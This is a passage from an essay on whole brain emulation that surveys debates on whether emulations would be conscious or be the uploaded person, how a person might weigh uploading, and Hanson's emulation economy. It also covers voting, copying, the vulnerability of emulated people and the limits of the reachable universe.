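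But this argument gives little direct support to emulation. Every species in it is alive, so Seth could accept the conclusion and still deny that computers are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel also reject the neuron-replacement argument, because they doubt that a chip could reproduce everything a neuron does. They disagree with each other about computers. Pober would assume that present chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to rule out consciousness in silicon if a machine behaves in sufficiently sophisticated ways.

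### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad asked their 67 respondents about digital minds in February and March 2025. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that one would be created was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These forecasts covered only minds with at least roughly a human capacity for welfare, and they allowed for the chance that a catastrophe would come first.

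The average conceals a large disagreement between groups.

| Respondents | Number | Median probability of digital minds by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% |

Seven forecasters are too few to prove much, but they were the group with the least professional stake in the subject. Most respondents had some connection to online communities that take digital minds seriously, such as LessWrong. Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey of 582 AI researchers, who gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AI with experiences by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The similar answers suggest that the choice of respondents did not distort the dates much, although AI researchers have no special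 knowledge of consciousness.

Philosophers of mind are more divided. In a 2020 survey, functionalism was their most popular theory of consciousness, but only 36% accepted it or leaned towards it. The 88% probability that Caviola and Saad's median respondent gave to conscious brain simulations therefore looks too high, although some people who reject functionalism would also expect emulations to be conscious.

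### Why the emulation's word is not enough

Asking an emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the question. If Dave would say that he is conscious, a faithful emulation of Dave will say so too, because it reproduces the processes that lead Dave to say it. Someone who began with even odds should still have even odds after hearing the answer. A complaint would tell us little more. If the emulation said that colours had gone dull, engineers would conclude that they had copied something badly and would correct it. The complaints would then stop, whether or not the emulation experienced any colour.

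Undergoing the procedure would not help settle the question either. Chalmers says that if surgeons installed the switch in his own head, he would report a constant red and become even more convinced that he was right. He would do the same if he were wrong. Pober and Schwitzgebel think it is reasonable to distrust reports from people halfway through such a procedure, because the dispute is about whether the procedure damages self-knowledge.

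Chalmers nevertheless expects most people to be persuaded once they have friends with partly artificial brains who behave as they always did. He may be right about friends, but in a study that Caviola and Saad cite, most members of the public doubted that very humanlike AI systems, including emulations, would have much experience, even when told to imagine that all experts were sure of it.

Experiments on ordinary brains can show which kinds of activity go with consciousness and which do not, and therefore that being made of neurons is not enough. But in people, the right activity always occurs in living tissue, so these experiments cannot show whether the tissue is also necessary. Engineers could remove one source of doubt by running emulations on machines with a separate physical component for each neuron. Tononi's supporters and Chalmers could then both expect the emulation to be conscious,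 though Seth would still have reason to doubt it.

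## Would an emulation be you?

Even if DigiDave is conscious and remembers everything Dave remembered, he might still be a new person who has inherited Dave's memories. Dave could have a twin who matched him molecule for molecule and had exactly the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Dave, the twin's survival would not save him. Chalmers uses this example to show that even if the right organisation is enough to make a being conscious, it isn't enough to make that being Dave.

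### Four views of survival

On the biological view, whose main defenders include the philosopher Eric Olson, a person is a living human animal and lasts as long as the animal stays alive. DigiDave is not an animal, so on this view he cannot be Dave. Gradual uploading is less clear, because a body might stay alive while chips replaced its brain, just as it can with an artificial heart.

On the psychological view, Dave survives if some later person is psychologically continuous with him. Olson, who criticises this view, says it supports uploading because DigiDave's mental life would resemble Dave's and be caused by it, much as Dave's mental life today resembles and follows from yesterday's. The wide version of the view allows any kind of cause, including a scan. The narrow version requires the same brain, or whatever that brain gradually turns into, to carry the memories forward.

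The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person survives as their closest continuer, the later being most continuous with them, provided it is continuous enough. BioDave is the closest continuer if he is still alive; otherwise, DigiDave may be.

The further-fact view holds that being Dave is a further fact, beyond all the facts about bodies and minds. Some supporters think it depends on an indivisible soul. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb reaches a similar position without appealing to a soul. He imagines linking your brain to his so that you see the flower on his table exactly as he sees it. There would still be two experiences, one his and one yours, and he has no idea what makes one of them his.

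| View | Destructive uploading | Gradual uploading | Nondestructive uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dave dies | Dave may survive while his body lives | Dave is BioDave |
| Psychological (wide) | Dave survives as DigiDave | Dave survives | Dave has two equal successors |
| Psychological (narrow) | Dave dies | Dave survives if the brain counts as the same one throughout | Dave is BioDave |
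| Closest continuer | Dave survives as DigiDave | Dave survives | Dave is BioDave |
| Further fact | Unknown | Unknown | Probably BioDave |

Philosophers disagree widely about personal identity. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 put the biological view at 19%. The 2009 survey also asked about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter. Of all respondents, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% death. Even among supporters of the psychological view, 22% chose death, which is the consistent answer for anyone who thinks survival requires the same brain.

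### When one person becomes two

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, imagines that technicians destroy Dave's brain and load his mind onto two computers, creating DigiDave 1 and DigiDave 2. If both were Dave, they would be the same person as each other. But they are plainly two people, because one can learn Greek while the other sleeps, and deleting one would leave the other running. They therefore cannot both be Dave, and since neither has the better claim, it seems that neither is.

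Duplication is awkward for the wide psychological view. On that view, loading the record once saves Dave, but he dies if a technician in another building loads it again, even though nothing has happened to the first computer. Nozick's view has the same problem, because when two continuers are equally close, neither is the original person.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that neither copy would be Dave but denied that this mattered. He argued that if one upload is as good as ordinary survival, adding another cannot make the outcome as bad as death. In his view, psychological continuity is what matters, and one person can be continuous with two successors. Dave could then look forward to both lives much as he now looks forward to next year.

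The American philosopher David Lewis suggested that there were two people all along, who shared one body until the upload separated them. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that anyone might already be several people. It also doesn't make sense of the ordinary wish to survive. If the second computer breaks after a day, one of the two people dies while the other lives on for centuries. But they shared every thought before the upload, so neither could sensibly hope to be the survivor. Lewis conceded that in such cases a person can rationally want only that someone continuous with them will live on.

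Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity is that a person's consciousness continues in every copy. Weir objects that if both copies are Dave, whatever is true of one should be true of the other, yet only one is learning Greek. A defender could reply that a person is a type with many tokens, just as A is one letter that appears three times in "banana". *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* uses this distinction to allow a person to branch.

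Cerullo's and Parfit's theories have almost the same practical implication for Dave, which is that he should not fear a second copy. Neither theory settles who would own Dave's house, but Parfit's has the advantage of leaving the logic of identity unchanged.

### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers gives one argument that destructive uploading kills the person uploaded and another that it doesn't. Both look plausible, but at least one must contain a mistake.

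The pessimistic argument starts with nondestructive uploading. BioDave wakes up with Dave's body, friends and bank account, and DigiDave wakes up in a computer. BioDave seems to be Dave, and DigiDave a copy. Destroying BioDave's brain would not change DigiDave, so it could hardly turn him from a copy into Dave. The argument concludes that destructive uploading leaves only a copy.

Nozick would reject the second step, since removing a rival can make DigiDave the closest continuer. This view makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to a different body. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to question the first step and treat the procedure as a split, after which BioDave and DigiDave both carry on what matters about Dave.

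The optimistic argument starts with gradual uploading. It seems clear that Dave survives when surgeons replace the first 1% of his brain. If he survives every later step too, he survives the whole process. Any step can be divided until each part replaces a single neuron, so someone who thinks that one of the steps kills him has to say that replacing one neuron can be fatal, even though people lose neurons all the time without dying.

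Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced instantly. If he survives that, he should also survive as DigiDave.

Weir objects that surviving the first step doesn't guarantee surviving the last. He thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive head injuries of that size, but nobody could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. This shows that replacing the brain in small steps isn't enough to prove that the person survives. The objection is less effective against someone who holds the psychological view, because Lego would destroy Dave's memory and character, while the circuits are supposed to preserve them.

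Chalmers also thinks that if Dave stays awake and his experience continues from each moment to the next, there is a single stream of consciousness and hence a single person. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider reply that there could be experience at every moment without it always being Dave's, since a new person might take over partway through. They add that a perfect replica would convince Dave's friends just as well as Dave would, so the friends' confidence is no evidence that he survived.

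Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the stages in between matter. A ship whose owners replace its planks over many years remains the same ship, but an exact duplicate built from scratch is a different one. If so, a slow replacement could preserve Dave even though an instant one could kill him.

### Whether speed and distance matter

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that no such difference exists. They imagine both procedures ending with physically identical artificial brains, so that only the route differs, and then connect the two procedures in stages.

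Wiley and Koene first compare scanning a brain to build a copy with replacing all its neurons instantly where they are. Even in the second case, each artificial neuron sits beside the one it replaces, perhaps tens of microns away, so the neuron's function jumps a short distance. If jumping ten microns is safe, they ask, why not a metre or a light year? Any limit would be arbitrary, and it would be odd if a copy were less Dave the further away technicians built it.

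They add that the tiny jumps in a human brain come to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. At ten microns each, 86 billion neurons would indeed make 860 kilometres, but this total means little because no single neuron moves far.

The second comparison is between instant and gradual replacement. Surgeons would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second to replace a whole brain in 100 days, or a million every second to do it in one day. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a particular speed should be fatal when the finished brains are identical down to the atom. They conclude that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy either both preserve the person or both fail to.

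Corabi and Schneider's doubts fit the second possibility. They find it mysterious how a person could leap from a brain into a computer without passing through the space between. They think gradual uploading has the same problem, because however long it takes, there must be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and a new mind begins. Chalmers replies that they have misunderstood the procedure. In his version, surgeons would replace the neurons one at a time, so a mind would be working throughout and there would be no such moment.

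His reply is convincing for chips inside a skull. Wiley and Koene add that if jumps through space are a problem, every replacement of a neuron by a chip involves one. They doubt that minds have locations, and they prefer to say that the person survives both procedures, as a book survives in a new copy. But a pessimist could accept their argument for treating the procedures alike and conclude that the person survives neither.

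In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber gives the best reason to treat gradual and sudden uploading differently. A garage can replace every part of your car over 20 years and it will still be your car. If the mechanics scrap it and build the same model from new parts overnight, you have a different car. People accept this without knowing exactly how quickly the parts can be replaced before it becomes a different car.

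Weber thinks the speed of replacement matters because of what he calls immanent causation, meaning that a thing's earlier state causes its own later state. Once a new part has worked as part of the whole for a while, it counts as an old part and helps cause the thing's next state. He imagines an object with 100 parts, in which each replacement takes three days to become an old part. Replacing one part a day leaves 97 old parts at any time. Replacing five a day leaves 85, and replacing ten leaves 70. If someone replaces all 100 at once, no old part is left to cause the next state. A brain built from a scan likewise contains no old parts.

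For a brain, the model's result depends on how quickly a chip becomes an old part, which nobody knows. If that took an hour, a one-day replacement would keep about 96% of the brain's parts old at any moment, but a one-hour replacement would end with no old parts. If it took a second, even the one-hour replacement would keep over 99.9% old. Weber accepts that there may be borderline speeds at which it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that Dave survives. He thinks this seems impossible only because people imagine their own future from the inside, where there either is an experience or isn't.

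Weber shows that someone can reasonably accept gradual uploading but refuse to be scanned and copied. Whether they should depends on whether a person, like a car, can survive having their parts replaced gradually. Both procedures preserve memories, character and plans equally well, so someone who cares only about those has no reason to prefer either one.

The narrow psychological view also offers much less than virtual immortality. Suppose Dave survives the gradual replacement of his brain with silicon. If an accident then destroys the silicon brain and technicians restore last week's backup, they are making a copy, and on the narrow view Dave died in the accident. On this view, sending him to another star as information would also kill him if the original were destroyed. The million-year lives that backups might allow therefore depend on the wide psychological view, the closest-continuer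 view or Parfit's claim that survival in the strict sense isn't what matters.

### Faxing a mind

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, the philosopher Jonah Goldwater (2021) argues that hopes of uploading rest on a confusion similar to one he had as a child, when he couldn't understand how his father's fax machine sent paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. A fax machine sends information, not paper, and the receiving machine prints it on a new sheet. In the same way, technicians could upload a mind only if the mind were itself information, and therefore an abstract object.

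Uploading requires people to be like novels, which survive in any accurate copy. Goldwater thinks most theories of personal identity, including the usual psychological ones, treat a person as a particular thing, like a painting, which is lost when its canvas burns even if a copy exists.

If they are, the puzzle about two copies disappears. DigiDave 1 and DigiDave 2 could both contain Dave without being identical to each other, just as two printed copies of a novel are different objects that contain the same novel.

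Goldwater denies that gradual replacement is uploading. He compares it to replacing a sheet of paper fibre by fibre, which is not the same as faxing it, and says that replacing a brain neuron by neuron produces a cyborg. He concludes that Chalmers cannot reason from the gradual procedure to the instant one. But Chalmers's argument depends on speeding up the replacement, not on whether it is called uploading. Also, in the version that uses radio, information does leave the skull.

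Defenders of the wide psychological view can also answer that a person is a series of connected mental states, and that a scan connects the last state in the brain to the first in the computer. This account does not require the person to travel down a cable. Each state is a particular event, although the pattern it continues could exist elsewhere.

The idea that people are abstract also has problems. Parfit thought it would be wrong to love a type as one loves a person, and Olson objects that abstract objects don't do anything. Goldwater replies that people love symphonies, and that an abstract person could act through a body, much as believers in souls say a soul does.

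In a harder case, someone is about to shoot BioDave and assures him that Dave is safe on a computer. A novel loses nothing when a copy burns, but BioDave would lose every experience he was about to have, and DigiDave would not have those experiences for him. Goldwater claims only that uploading is impossible unless people are abstract, not that they are.

### Whether survival would still be worth wanting

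Weir's main argument is against transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape human limits such as ageing and death. They want to be uploaded so that they themselves can enjoy a long and wonderful future. To show that this is possible, they usually say that a person is just a pattern of memories and character, which a computer can preserve. Weir thinks this view of what a person is undermines their hope of enjoying that future themselves.

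He takes the reason from Parfit, who compared people to nations. Nobody thinks there must be a hidden fact about whether England was the same nation after the Norman conquest of 1066. Once historians know how its people, language and laws changed, whether to call it the same nation is a choice of words. If people are like this, whether DigiDave is Dave is also partly a choice of words, and such a choice seems too shallow to care about the way people care about life and death. Only the further-fact view makes survival as important as it feels. But on that view, nobody can tell whether Dave's soul, or whatever makes him Dave, would follow his memories into a computer.

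The American philosopher Ernest Sosa offers a way to resist the first half of the dilemma. Someone who loves cubes and learns that they are solids with six square faces should start to value such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Likewise, people who learn that survival is psychological continuity should value continuity. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably lose interest on learning that it is ordinary purple quartz. He thinks Parfit's view of identity is a disappointment of this kind.

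A better reply is that the disappointment would apply to ordinary life as well. If survival is only continuity, that is all Dave gets from waking up tomorrow or from a heart operation. He would still have as much reason to want a faithful upload as to want the operation. Weir's argument shows only that uploading and going on living may both matter less than people suppose, not that uploading is worse.

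This makes it harder to present uploading as an escape from the worst thing that can happen to anyone. Parfit found that his own death seemed less bad once he described it as the end of certain connections between experiences. Weir adds that on this view the value of a future life falls as those connections weaken, so people have reason to avoid enhancements that would quickly make them very different. Transhumanists who hope to become vastly more intelligent would therefore have to do so slowly.

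The dilemma also affects the person-affecting case for saving people now alive. If whether Dave survives uploading is partly a choice of words, then so is part of the difference between saving existing people and creating new ones.

### Choosing while healthy

A person offered an upload may have to decide without knowing which theory is true. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, considers the risk that an upload would be unconscious and recommends refusing. The same reasoning applies to the risk that it would be conscious but a different person.

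Agar supposes that a healthy person is 80% sure of surviving destructive uploading. By uploading, they would take a 20% chance of losing a life that medicine may already have made very long and free of disease, since he expects such medicine to arrive before uploading does. Uploading is worth that risk only if life as an upload would be more than 1.25 times (1/0.8) as valuable as the life they would otherwise keep.

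Agar doubts that even the extra benefits of a superhuman mind and an enormous lifespan would be worth that much to the person choosing. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the first million buys most of what they want. Someone who is already healthy and clever may feel the same about further enhancement. It might even destroy what they value, for instance if a vastly more intelligent parent stopped caring about their children.

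Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that people can't avoid everything that might kill them, because almost anything might. A commentary published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, explains that a tiny probability can settle a bet about an infinite reward, such as heaven, but not one about finite gains and losses. Agar is open to this criticism when he writes that his argument needs only a probability above zero. But elsewhere he accepts that the size of the probability matters, and his own figure of 20% is far from tiny.

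How confident a person needs to be that an upload would be them depends mostly on how much they value the distant future. For example, they might expect another 1,400 years with rejuvenation medicine or a million years as an upload with backups, with each year equally good.

| How the person values extra years | Chance of survival needed to accept |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 0.14% |
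| Doubling a life makes it 1.67 times as valuable | 0.8% |
| Each year counts for 3% less than the one before | 98% |

Agar's advice to refuse at 80% is therefore right for someone who discounts the future by 3% a year, but badly wrong for someone who values every year equally. If life as an upload were twice as good, the first person's break-even probability would fall from 98% to 49%.

Few healthy people would have to make this choice quickly. At a yearly death rate of 0.07%, someone who waits ten years has about a 0.7% chance of dying in that time. Procedures could become safer while they wait, though the question of identity would probably remain unanswered. What an emulation says about itself is no better evidence that the person survived than that the emulation is conscious. One practitioner surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues observed that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic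 about uploading would still be enthusiastic afterwards. Weir doubts that superintelligence could settle the question if identity is a further fact, because no amount of computing can derive it from facts about brains and behaviour.

Gradual uploading is the best procedure to wait for, because it does at least as well as destructive uploading on every theory in the first table and better on some. If a harmless scanner became available, a healthy person could also store a scan without running it. On the wide psychological view, this would be a backup in case of an accident. It would not benefit them on the biological view, but they would have lost nothing by making it.

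### Choosing while dying

Gäb imagines a patient on the last day of life. For a small fee, a man offers to scan the patient's brain and run the result on a company's servers. Gäb thinks nobody knows whether the patient would survive, but that the patient should probably accept, having nothing to lose. Agar agrees that uploading could be rational for terminally ill people.

Preserving the brain might be a better option because it postpones the choice. Chalmers points out that people's views about uploading should affect the instructions they leave. Someone unsure whether an emulation would be them could ask future doctors to repair and wake the original brain, and to make a destructive scan only if repair looks hopeless. Someone convinced by the wide psychological view could accept whichever method works first.

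But a dying person can lose something by uploading. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper of the same name, mentions the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. McKenzie and colleagues note that whoever controls the computer may not care about the emulated person's interests, and that this is more worrying for people who believe the emulation would be them.

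If the emulation is someone else, the patient dies either way and, from a selfish point of view, loses only the fee and a few hours. If it is the patient, the value of accepting depends on how the emulation will live. Suppose a good emulated life is worth 1 and an abused one is worth −10. Accepting is then worthwhile only if the risk of abuse is below one in 11, or about 9%. A higher chance that the emulation is the patient raises the stakes but doesn't change that limit. A patient who also cares about other people should apply the same limit even if certain that the emulation would be someone else, because that person would have to live the life the patient chose for them.

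## How would emulated people live?

A dying patient who accepts uploading is betting that the emulation will have a good life. That life could be very different from anyone's today, because an emulation is software. Whoever controlled its computer, whether the emulation itself or someone else, could copy it, pause it, speed it up, back it up and edit its mind.

Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised the long reflection, has written the most detailed account of such lives. He sketched an economy of emulated workers in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and described it at length in *The Age of Em* (2016).

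### Copying, pausing, speed, backups and editing

Copying would save years of education. A firm could train one emulated lawyer and soon have a million equally good ones. But the copies would compete with the original for work and might all claim her house. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg asks whether copies would start with equal shares of the original's property, and what an inactive backup would own.

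Backups would let emulated people survive accidents, but the backups could also be stolen. People could pause themselves to skip a dull decade or wait for better hardware. If someone else paused them, they could not object or even notice, and Gizmodo raises the question of whether emulations should have a right to run in real time.

An emulated person running at 1,000 times human speed could live 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. Talking to a friend running at ordinary speed would be frustrating, because a ten-second reply would seem to take almost three hours. Hanson expects people at different speeds to form separate cultures, with the fastest ranked highest.

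Editing an emulated mind might remove chronic pain or a phobia, but it might also remove the wish to complain. Hanson warns that experimenters could try the equivalent of drugs or torture on a copy, reset it and try again until something worked.

### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who will agree to be copied if the copy's life would be worth living. A lender pays for the copy's computer, and the copy repays the loan from her wages. As long as lawyers earn more than the lowest income she would accept, another copy is worth making, so the copies multiply and wages fall. This happens even if most lawyers refuse to be copied, because a few willing ones can fill the whole market.

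In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson breaks the final wage into three parts: the hardware cost, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two good workers to compete for the job.

Suppose that human lawyers earn $100 an hour, that an emulation's computer costs $1 an hour, and that a million copies share a training cost of $1 million. A copy that works for 8 hours a day and rests for 16 needs $24 of hardware a day, so she must earn $3 for each working hour. If she works for 12 hours, she needs only $2. A copy that works for 8 hours and then ends needs $1, plus about 13 cents for training. Competition would therefore push the wage from $100 towards $1.13 and favour workers with no leisure at all. A biological lawyer who needed $40 a day to live would have to charge at least $5 an hour. (Running twice as fast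 would not change these sums, because it would double both the cost and the output.)

Hanson estimates that once emulations of about 1,000 people were competing for jobs, almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware. Most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. They would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, typically at about 1,000 times human speed, and short-lived copies would do most of the work. Because factories could make workers as fast as they made machines, he expects the economy to double every few weeks.

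The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) finds that growth rate absurd because planning rules, scarce materials and any jobs that still needed a human would slow the economy down. This is a good objection to the growth forecast, but wages could fall to the cost of hardware even in a slower economy.

Hanson thinks that emulated workers would mostly be glad to exist. They would be poor but need never be hungry or ill, and they could spend free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. He expects them to see the end of a short-lived copy as like forgetting a party after drinking too much. That is reasonable if the copy and the original are the same person, who loses only a day's memories, but if each copy is a new person, most of the workforce dies within a day of coming into existence.

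Caplan also asks why employers would copy ordinary people when they could choose humble workaholics who never complain. Hanson himself expects selection to favour people who will work for the lowest wages and value life even when it is hard. Their contentment would be weak evidence that the system was good, since employers would have chosen them for being easily satisfied.

### Whether the law could limit copying

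A government could license copies or set a minimum wage, but Hanson argues that employers would use hidden copies and business would move to countries with looser rules. In the example, an employer who evaded a minimum wage of $50 could save almost $49 an hour. He accepts that strong worldwide coordination could prevent the fall in wages, but only with intrusive surveillance. He would rather tax copies and compensate people who lose their wages, though he notes that this would take money from poor copies and give it to richer humans.

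His objection is weaker while each emulation needs a lot of hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, estimates that each would need about 20,000 of the chips used for advanced AI, so an employer would have to hide a data centre to run even one in secret. Limits on copying could work at first, if the main countries agreed on them, but would become harder to enforce as the hardware shrank.

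### What cheaper AI does to the model

Hanson expects emulated people to find jobs because he assumes that emulation will arrive well before AI can do most human work. He told io9 that the AI researchers he had asked thought their subfields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in 20 years, which implied another two to four centuries of work. AI has advanced far faster than that.

Emulated workers would also cost much more than human professionals or AI models. On the 2026 essay's figures, an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour and could run at up to five times human speed, so the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

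In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson replies that emulations and other software would share the same hardware, and that jobs vary so much that emulations would stay competitive at some of them. He thinks his model would remain useful even if emulations earned only 10% of the world's income, and he gives it an 80% chance of being useful. He assumes that no single breakthrough will produce AGI, but AI could also overtake people gradually before the first emulation exists. Sharing hardware would not help emulations much either if they need thousands of times more of it than other software does for the same work.

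Cheap AI therefore removes most of the reason to employ emulations. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI became competitive on cost. The prediction about wages remains, however. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result without emulations in *We Won't be Missed*, where wages after AGI converge on the cost of the computing resources that could do the same work. Emulated people would then live on savings or support, much like everyone else, but would also have to pay for their computers.

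### Sharing with minds that need very little

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what digital minds could claim from everyone else. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Nozick had earlier imagined a "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians seem obliged to let it consume everyone.

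Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which such beings could arise. Some depend only on how many minds a given amount of resources can support. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Others depend on how the minds are designed. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer could make the pleasures equally strong, or design a mind that wanted only things that were easy to provide.

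Large numbers of digital minds would strain ordinary ideas of fairness. Suppose a government has $80 trillion a year for a basic income, enough to give 8 billion people $10,000 each. If 792 billion digital minds join them, everyone gets $100. The digital minds might live well on that, but the humans would starve. Giving the money to whoever benefits most from it would leave the humans with even less.

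Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view this is almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything, and humans could still be immensely rich if digital minds made the economy large enough. The economy would have to be 10,000 times as large as today's for 0.01% of it to equal what people produce now. The split is attractive for a civilisation with galaxies to divide, but imposing it before the economy had grown enough would be a disaster.

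Humans would also need the digital majority to keep the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating minds that want to keep it. They understand why people might object to engineering someone's consent, but reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, and there may be no natural default. This defence doesn't cover emulations, because their natural default is the character of the person scanned.

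Emulated people might even lose out from such a bargain. They could benefit from copying and speed, but they would still have human pains and human tastes that take many resources to satisfy. If thousands of happy designed minds could run on the hardware that one emulation needs, the argument for favouring digital minds over humans would also be a reason to favour those minds over the emulation.

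### Why one vote per copy fails

One vote per person works partly because producing a new voter takes about 18 years. In an election with 100 million voters, someone who could afford more than 100 million loyal copies could outvote everyone else and delete the copies the next day. A ruler could also fill an army with loyal copies.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. This would remove the incentive to make copies for extra votes, but it would become unfair over time. After 30 years, 1,000 copies may have different friends, jobs and opinions, yet each would still have a thousandth of a vote. Hanson considers weighting votes by how fast each emulation runs, which would need close monitoring and would give more power to those who could pay to run faster.

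Controlling copying in advance would be better than giving copies less than a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would surely restrict it. They might require a deposit large enough to support each child, or issue a limited number of permits. The same rules could apply to copies, and each permitted copy could then have a full vote. These rules would also protect a basic income, but societies would still have to decide how to treat copies made illegally. Denying these copies votes would punish them for how they were created, while granting them votes would reward whoever made them.

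### At the mercy of whoever runs the computer

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares an emulation to a small child who never grows up. He treats one person as vulnerable to another when the first needs something that only the second can supply, and the second is free to withhold it. An emulation needs electricity, memory and a tolerable virtual world, and may depend on one supplier for all three. Anyone with access to the system could also erase, change or copy the emulation without its knowledge.

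Theft would be especially dangerous because the original would remain, so it could go unnoticed. Hanson imagines one stolen copy becoming millions of slaves. A thief could also torture a copy for its secrets, or threaten to do so to control the original, and the torture would leave no physical evidence.

Hanson argues that slavery would bring little profit once free workers accepted wages near subsistence. This would not protect the first emulations, because in the lawyer example the owner of an enslaved copy could make at least $97 an hour while the wage is still $100. Hanson also doubts that employers would use pain, since they rarely do so in advanced jobs today. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if employers hurt them, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard partly because they feared execution. An emulation that could not leave would be in the same position as those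 scientists. Sadistic owners might also hurt emulations even if it brought no profit.

One protection is to require an emulation's consent before it works. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, support this but think it isn't enough, because someone could engineer the consent, or copies of one unusually compliant person could form an exploited underclass. They would therefore also forbid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

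Physical security could help protect emulations from thieves. Hanson suggests artificial skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in. But this would kill an emulation that had no backup, and if there were a backup, a thief could try to steal that instead. It also wouldn't protect an emulation from an owner who had the keys.

Bostrom and Shulman want something like child protection services for digital minds, with the power to inspect private computers. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that looked at everything, reported only whether it had found a crime, and discarded its memories. Anyone could check its published code beforehand. Such inspections might work in registered data centres, but criminals could encrypt their computers or never register them. A government that could look inside every mind would also endanger the people it protected.

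Chomanski prefers competing institutions to a single central authority. If an emulation could move to another host whenever it liked, no host would have complete power over it. But its current host would have to let it go and delete every copy left behind. The most promising arrangement combines a right to leave with inspectors who don't work for the host, though neither would protect a copy that nobody knows exists.

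### People who would be left out

People who refused uploading could live very well if they owned part of the new economy. Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong to call them marginalised when they would own so much of it. But their high average wealth would not help those who owned nothing. Hanson says that people without assets might or might not receive charity, and that emulations might offer to upload them instead of giving them money. This would be a terrible offer for anyone who believes that uploading is death.

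Their property might not be safe either. Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing it. If emulations ran fast enough for 100 generations to pass in one calendar year, the chance would be 39% a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). At five times human speed, a 25-year generation would last five calendar years, and the yearly chance would be 0.1%. Hanson replies that people rarely rob groups they live and trade with, and recommends integrating emulations into ordinary society.

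Others would want to upload but could not pay. At $40,000 an hour, a year of emulated life would cost $350 million, and the price would have to fall 10,000-fold to reach $35,000 a year. Hanson expects retirement to be cheap because retired emulations could run slowly, but according to the 2026 essay, most of the chips are needed to hold the brain's data in memory, and a slow emulation would need them too. Investors might pay for a few exceptional workers, though cheap AI would leave them little reason to.

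Most people who have died left no brain to scan. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners how long after the heart stops, even in a cooled body, it becomes impossible ever to trace 95% of the brain's synapses to their neurons. Most estimated that the chance of this reaches 50% between three hours and five days. People who die alone or far from help may therefore miss the chance to be emulated, even if they had paid for preservation.

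People whose brains were preserved might be uploaded too early. Hanson thought many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains. Sandberg warns that early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, whom researchers would have a duty to look after. Someone arranging preservation now could reasonably leave instructions not to be among the first uploaded.

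## How much of the universe could be reached?

The first emulated people would compete for scarce computers, but a civilisation that spread through space could run vastly more emulations. The number would depend on how many stars it could reach before the expansion of space put the rest out of range.

### The edge of the reachable universe

Galaxies that gravity does not bind together are moving apart at an increasing rate. Cosmologists call the unknown cause dark energy. If its strength stays constant, as the leading model assumes, the distances between these galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Because light travels at a fixed speed, it takes longer to cross the widening gaps and never reaches galaxies beyond a certain distance.

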